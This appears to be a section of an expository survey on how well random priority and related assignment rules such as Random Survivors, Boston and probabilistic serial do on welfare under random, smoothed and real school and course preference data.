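For 10,000 agents with unit-range values, random priority guarantees only 1.4 per cent of the best total, but an organiser may never meet the valuations that produce this worst case. When valuations are drawn at random under the standard models, random priority achieves more than half of the best total, and often more than 90 per cent, however large the group. How well these results apply in practice depends on how closely the models resemble real preferences.

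### Independent values

Deng, Gao and Zhang (2017), in *Smoothed and Average-case Approximation Ratios of Mechanisms*, fix each agent's highest value at 1 and its lowest at 0, and draw the others independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They prove that the ratio of the highest possible total value to random priority's total averages at most 1 + e, or about 3.72, in large groups. Gao and Zhang (2019), in *Average-case Analysis of the Assignment Problem with Independent Preferences*, allow any fixed distribution between 0 and 1 and prove a bound of 1/μ, where μ is the mean value. This lowers the bound for uniform values to 2.

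The proofs use the fact, from the second section, that random priority gives each agent at least the average of its values. The total is therefore at least the sum of all n² values divided by n, which is close to μn when the values are independent. The best total is at most n, so the ratio is at most about 1/μ. The ratio can be of order √n when the total is much lower, but this is so rare that it barely affects the average.

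A blind draw also yields about μn, as Deng and colleagues point out for uniform values. The bound is therefore no reason for an organiser to prefer random priority to a blind draw.

Taking the agents' choices into account gives a much better figure. Suppose for simplicity that all n² values are independent draws, with no fixed 0 or 1. An agent who picks when m items remain gets the best of m independent draws, because the earlier picks did not depend on its values. With uniform values, the best of these averages m/(m + 1). For 100 agents the expected total is about 95.8, compared with about 98.4 for the best matching.

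If each value is instead 1 with a chance of 10 per cent and otherwise 0, Gao and Zhang's bound guarantees only a tenth of the best total. But an agent who picks from m items finds none worth 1 with probability 0.9^m. Over all the agents, these probabilities add up to about 9, so random priority satisfies about 91 agents out of 100 on average, or 991 out of 1,000. If the chance of a 1 is fixed at any level above zero, random priority's share of the best total approaches 100 per cent as the group grows.

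Gao and Zhang also let each value have its own distribution. They show that the average ratio stays below a constant if the n² means add up to at least a constant multiple of n² and the variances add up to something that grows faster than n. The condition on the means accounts for most of this result, because a blind draw achieves a constant share of the maximum welfare whenever the average value stays above a fixed level. That condition also excludes the hardest instances. In the third section's instance with 14 flexible agents out of 100, the average value is 0.019, and in larger versions it falls roughly as 2/n.

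### Adding noise to the worst case

*Smoothed analysis* is a compromise between worst-case and average-case analysis. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it to explain why the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear programs, is fast in practice although some contrived inputs make it extremely slow. An adversary chooses an input, small random errors alter it, and the analysis measures the expected performance on the altered input. If performance is good whatever input the adversary chooses, the bad inputs are isolated, and imprecise real data will rarely match one.

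Deng and colleagues let the adversary choose unit-range valuations, then add normally distributed noise to every value except each agent's fixed 0 and 1, on the condition that all values stay between 0 and 1. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the expected ratio in large groups is less than 2e^(3/2)/σ, or about 9/σ, which does not grow with the number of agents. Their intuition is that the hard instances require all agents to rank the items identically, and noise makes the rankings differ.

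The noise also adds value. A value that starts at 0 can only rise, and it rises by about 0.8σ on average. A blind draw then yields at least about 0.8σn, so the ratio is at most about 1.25/σ. With 10,000 agents and σ = 0.05, the best total on the worst instance with identical rankings is about 141 before the noise, and random priority achieves about 2. After the noise, even a blind draw achieves about 400. The noise removes the worst case because it makes every agent place some value on nearly every item.

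The amount of noise also depends on the choice of norm, because Deng and colleagues multiply σ by a norm of the whole table of values. The figures above use the largest entry, which is always 1. The Euclidean norm is at least √n, so with 10,000 agents and a σ of 0.01, the noise would have a standard deviation of at least 1, enough to obscure the original values.

### Rare high values

Random priority can still lose a constant share of welfare if high values become rarer as the group grows. Caragiannis, Gkatzelis and Homrighausen (2026), in *The Distortion of Prior-Independent b-Matching Mechanisms*, prove that no ordinal rule can then guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of the best expected total, even if the organiser knows the distribution and all values are independent draws from it. This is equivalent to a distortion of at least e/(e − 1), about 1.58.

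In their example, each value is 1 with probability 1/n² and otherwise 0, and each agent orders tied items at random. With 100 agents there are 10,000 values, and on average one of them is 1. The best matching has an expected total of at least 0.98.

An ordinal rule receives 100 complete rankings. An agent who values a single item at 1 ranks that item first, but agents who value every item at 0 also rank some item first. An agent's first choice is therefore worth 1 to that agent with a probability of about 1 per cent, and any other item with a probability of at most 0.01 per cent. The rule can do little better than give as many agents as possible their first choice.

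Many agents still miss their favourite item because others share it. With 100 agents and 100 items, the chance that nobody ranks a particular item first is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so on average only 63.4 items are anybody's favourite. The rule's expected total is therefore at most about 0.64. As n grows, this bound approaches 1 − 1/e.

Random priority does worse, at about 0.5. An agent who picks after k others gets its favourite with probability 1 − k/100, which averages 50.5 per cent over all positions. More generally, with n agents and n items, if each agent's favourite is independently equally likely to be any item, random priority gives each agent its favourite with probability (n + 1)/(2n), and so achieves more than half of the best expected total.

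Caragiannis and colleagues compare two expected totals here, whereas Deng and colleagues average the ratio over instances. An average ratio would be undefined in this example, because more than a third of the time nobody values any item and both totals are 0.

### Random Survivors

The *Random Survivors* rule of Caragiannis and colleagues reaches the 63 per cent limit. When each agent receives one item, agents report only their favourite. Each item goes to an agent chosen uniformly at random from those who named it, and the organiser then hands out the unclaimed items arbitrarily. The name comes from the general version, in which agents may receive several items. That version first eliminates some agents at random, with larger quotas making elimination more likely, but it eliminates no one when each agent receives one item.

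A counting argument gives each agent's chance of its favourite. The probability that somebody names a given item is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, and the rule satisfies exactly one agent for each item named. The expected number of satisfied agents is therefore n times this probability. All agents are in the same position, so each gets its favourite with probability

1 − (1 − 1/n)^n ≥ 1 − 1/e.

For two agents this is 75 per cent, because half the time they want different items and otherwise they toss a coin for the item they both want. For 100 agents it is 63.4 per cent.

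No matching can give an agent more than the value of its favourite item, so the rule achieves at least 63 per cent of the best expected total. Each agent's values may come from a different distribution, unknown to the organiser, and an agent's values for different items may depend on each other. The proof assumes only that values are independent between agents and that each item is equally likely to be an agent's favourite, a condition Caragiannis and colleagues call *unbiased favourites*.

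The organiser can also run the rule as a queue in random order. Each agent takes its favourite item if it is still there, and otherwise waits until everybody else has had a turn. Under random priority, an agent who misses its favourite immediately takes its next available choice, which may be the favourite of somebody further back. Making these agents wait raises an agent's chance of getting its favourite from 50 to 63 per cent.

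The order has to be random. Suppose the organiser calls agents in a fixed order and settles each one's item immediately, and let β be the first n − 1 agents' average chance of getting their favourite. The last agent's favourite is then already taken with probability at least β(n − 1)/n. A higher β helps the early agents but hurts the last one, so some agent's chance of getting their favourite is at most n/(2n − 1), which is close to one half when n is large.

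Random Survivors is truthful only in a weaker sense, called *Bayesian incentive compatibility*. An agent does best by naming its true favourite if the others are honest and it has no idea which items they want. All items then look equally contested, so naming another item would give it the same chance of getting something it likes less.

An agent who knows more can gain by lying. In the first section's three-agent example, honest agents all name item 1, and A expects 0.63, the same as under random priority. If A names item 2 instead, it gets that item for certain, worth 0.9. B and C then toss a coin for item 1, so A's lie happens to produce the best total, 1.9.

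### Simulated rankings

*Average-case comparison of random assignment algorithms* (Lo and Wilson, 2016) compares assignment rules on random rankings. It gives every agent evenly spaced values, from n for its first choice down to 1 for its last, and assumes that agents report honestly. In the main model, each agent's ranking is independent and uniformly random. Lo and Wilson computed exact results for three and four agents and sampled 10,000 sets of rankings for each larger number of agents.

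The rules they tested include two less familiar ones, *Boston* and *Yankee Swap*. Boston, based on a school assignment procedure, works in rounds. In round r, each agent still waiting claims its r-th choice if that item is free, and a priority order settles competing claims. Yankee Swap, based on a party game, lets each player in turn take a free item or steal somebody else's. Lo and Wilson follow it with top trading cycles.

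| Agents | Blind draw | Random priority | Probabilistic serial | Boston | Yankee Swap with trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 58.8% | 93.7% | 95.2% | 94.9% | 97.7% |
| 50 | 51.8% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 96.8% | 98.9% |

The figures are average shares of the highest possible total welfare. Random priority is never more than 4 percentage points behind the leading rule here. With three agents it is slightly ahead of probabilistic serial, at 96.8 against 96.6 per cent. With four agents, two rules beat probabilistic serial, but both give agents a reason to lie about their preferences.

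Lo and Wilson also tried two distributions that make agents' rankings somewhat more alike. One treats all collections of rankings as equally likely, regardless of which agent holds which ranking, and the other also ignores the items' names. With four agents, random priority achieves 95.6 per cent under both. But these distributions add little agreement. Under the first, two given agents out of four submit the same ranking 8 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent when rankings are independent.

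The high shares also owe something to evenly spaced values. Pritchard and Wilson (2022), in *Asymptotic welfare performance of Boston assignment algorithms*, worked out which choices agents get in very large groups with independent, uniform rankings:

| | First choice | One of top two | One of top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random priority | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| Boston, with bids only for free items | 63% | 72% | 78% |
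| Boston, as described above | 63% | 75% | 80% |

If values are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, a third choice among 1,000 items is worth 0.998, so all three rules approach 100 per cent of the best total. But if agents care only about their first choice, random priority satisfies half of them and the best matching satisfies 63 per cent. Random priority therefore achieves 79 per cent of the best total. The Boston rule's first round does the same as Random Survivors, which is why both give 63 per cent.

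### When agents want the same items

All these models spread favourites almost evenly over the items. With 100 agents and uniform rankings, the most popular item is typically the favourite of about four agents. In the instance with 14 flexible agents, all 100 agents have the same favourite. Random Survivors would then give one agent that item and assign the other agents' items at random, achieving 14 per cent of the best possible total welfare, the same as every other anonymous ordinal rule.

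Caragiannis and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on their assumption. If every pair of agent and item has its own unknown distribution, all the value may lie in a single pair, and no rule can guarantee anything useful without this information. They leave open what is possible between their assumption and this extreme.

Agents can agree on how to rank the items without random priority losing much welfare. Yeon-Koo Che and Olivier Tercieux studied a model in which an item's worth depends on a quality that everybody judges alike and on the agent's personal taste. *Stability in Repeated Matching Markets* (2020) uses their result that, in large markets, random priority gives each agent an item of random quality that suits its taste almost perfectly. Total welfare then approaches the highest possible, because everybody values quality equally and so the total doesn't depend on who gets the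 best items. The model excludes the instances where random priority does badly, in which agents share a ranking but differ greatly in how strongly they prefer some items to others.

The hard instances also depend on most agents valuing very little beyond the contested items. Suppose we add 100 agents and 100 items to the instance with 14 flexible agents. Each new agent has a different new item as its favourite, and the original agents rank the new items last. Random priority's total rises from 1.9 to 101.9 and the best total from 14 to 114, raising its share of the best total from 14 to 89 per cent, although the original agents are no better off.

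### School and course data

Ortega and Klein (2022), in *The Cost of Strategy-Proofness in School Choice*, used the preferences of 10,131 students over 244 secondary schools in Budapest in 2015. These preferences were highly correlated. Ortega and Klein treated the rankings as honest because Hungary assigns places by *deferred acceptance*, in which schools provisionally hold their highest-priority applicants and students cannot gain by misreporting their preferences.

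They compared it with top trading cycles, in which schools' priorities determine who can trade, and with a rule that minimises the average rank students give their assigned schools. The rank-minimising rule ignores priorities, and students can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

| | Minimising ranks | Top trading cycles | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank of the school assigned | 1.48 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
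| Worst rank | 5.7 | 14 | 13 |
| Students without a place | 2,559 | 2,508 | 2,704 |

Ortega and Klein did not include random priority among their rules, but they cite a result by Marek Pycia that all truthful and efficient rules produce the same distribution of ranks in large markets. On that basis, top trading cycles can stand in for random priority, and requiring truthfulness in Budapest moves the average student about 0.4 of a place down their list.

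The gap is sometimes larger in the uniform model. With 100 agents and 100 items, random priority gives an average rank of 4.2, which grows logarithmically with the number of agents and items, while the rank-minimising average stays below 2 in the limit. Ortega and Klein nevertheless conclude that the truthful rules do worse in Budapest than in the random model. They measure position as a percentile of each student's list, and top trading cycles puts the average student at the 29th percentile, compared with the 16th when ranks are minimised. The students listed only about four schools each, so moving one place on a list changes the percentile a lot. When Ortega and Klein used estimated preferences instead of these short lists, the gap widened.

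The comparison assumes that students report their preferences honestly under the rank-minimising rule. When Ortega and Klein let between 20 and 80 per cent of the students who could gain by misreporting do so, the distribution of ranks hardly changed.

Results for rankings are similar in course allocation. Bichler, Merting and Uzunoglu (2018), in *Assigning Course Schedules*, collected the preferences of 1,415 students in one term and 1,736 in another at the Technical University of Munich, where students needed places in tutor groups for up to four classes. They ran a version of probabilistic serial for bundles of courses and simulated random priority on the same preferences. Probabilistic serial did slightly better on average rank and on the number of students matched. Its main advantage was that it avoided the substantial envy found under random priority.

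When places are scarce, many students do compete for the same ones. *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* (2025), which uses survey data from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, reports that under serial dictatorship the number of students who get no class they want grows linearly as enrolment rises and capacities stay fixed. The survey also asked how satisfied students were with courses, but the paper calls the answers "likely shaky" estimates. The Budapest and Munich studies measure outcomes by rank, so they cannot show whether students with similar rankings differ in the strength of their preferences as much as the agents in the hard instances do.
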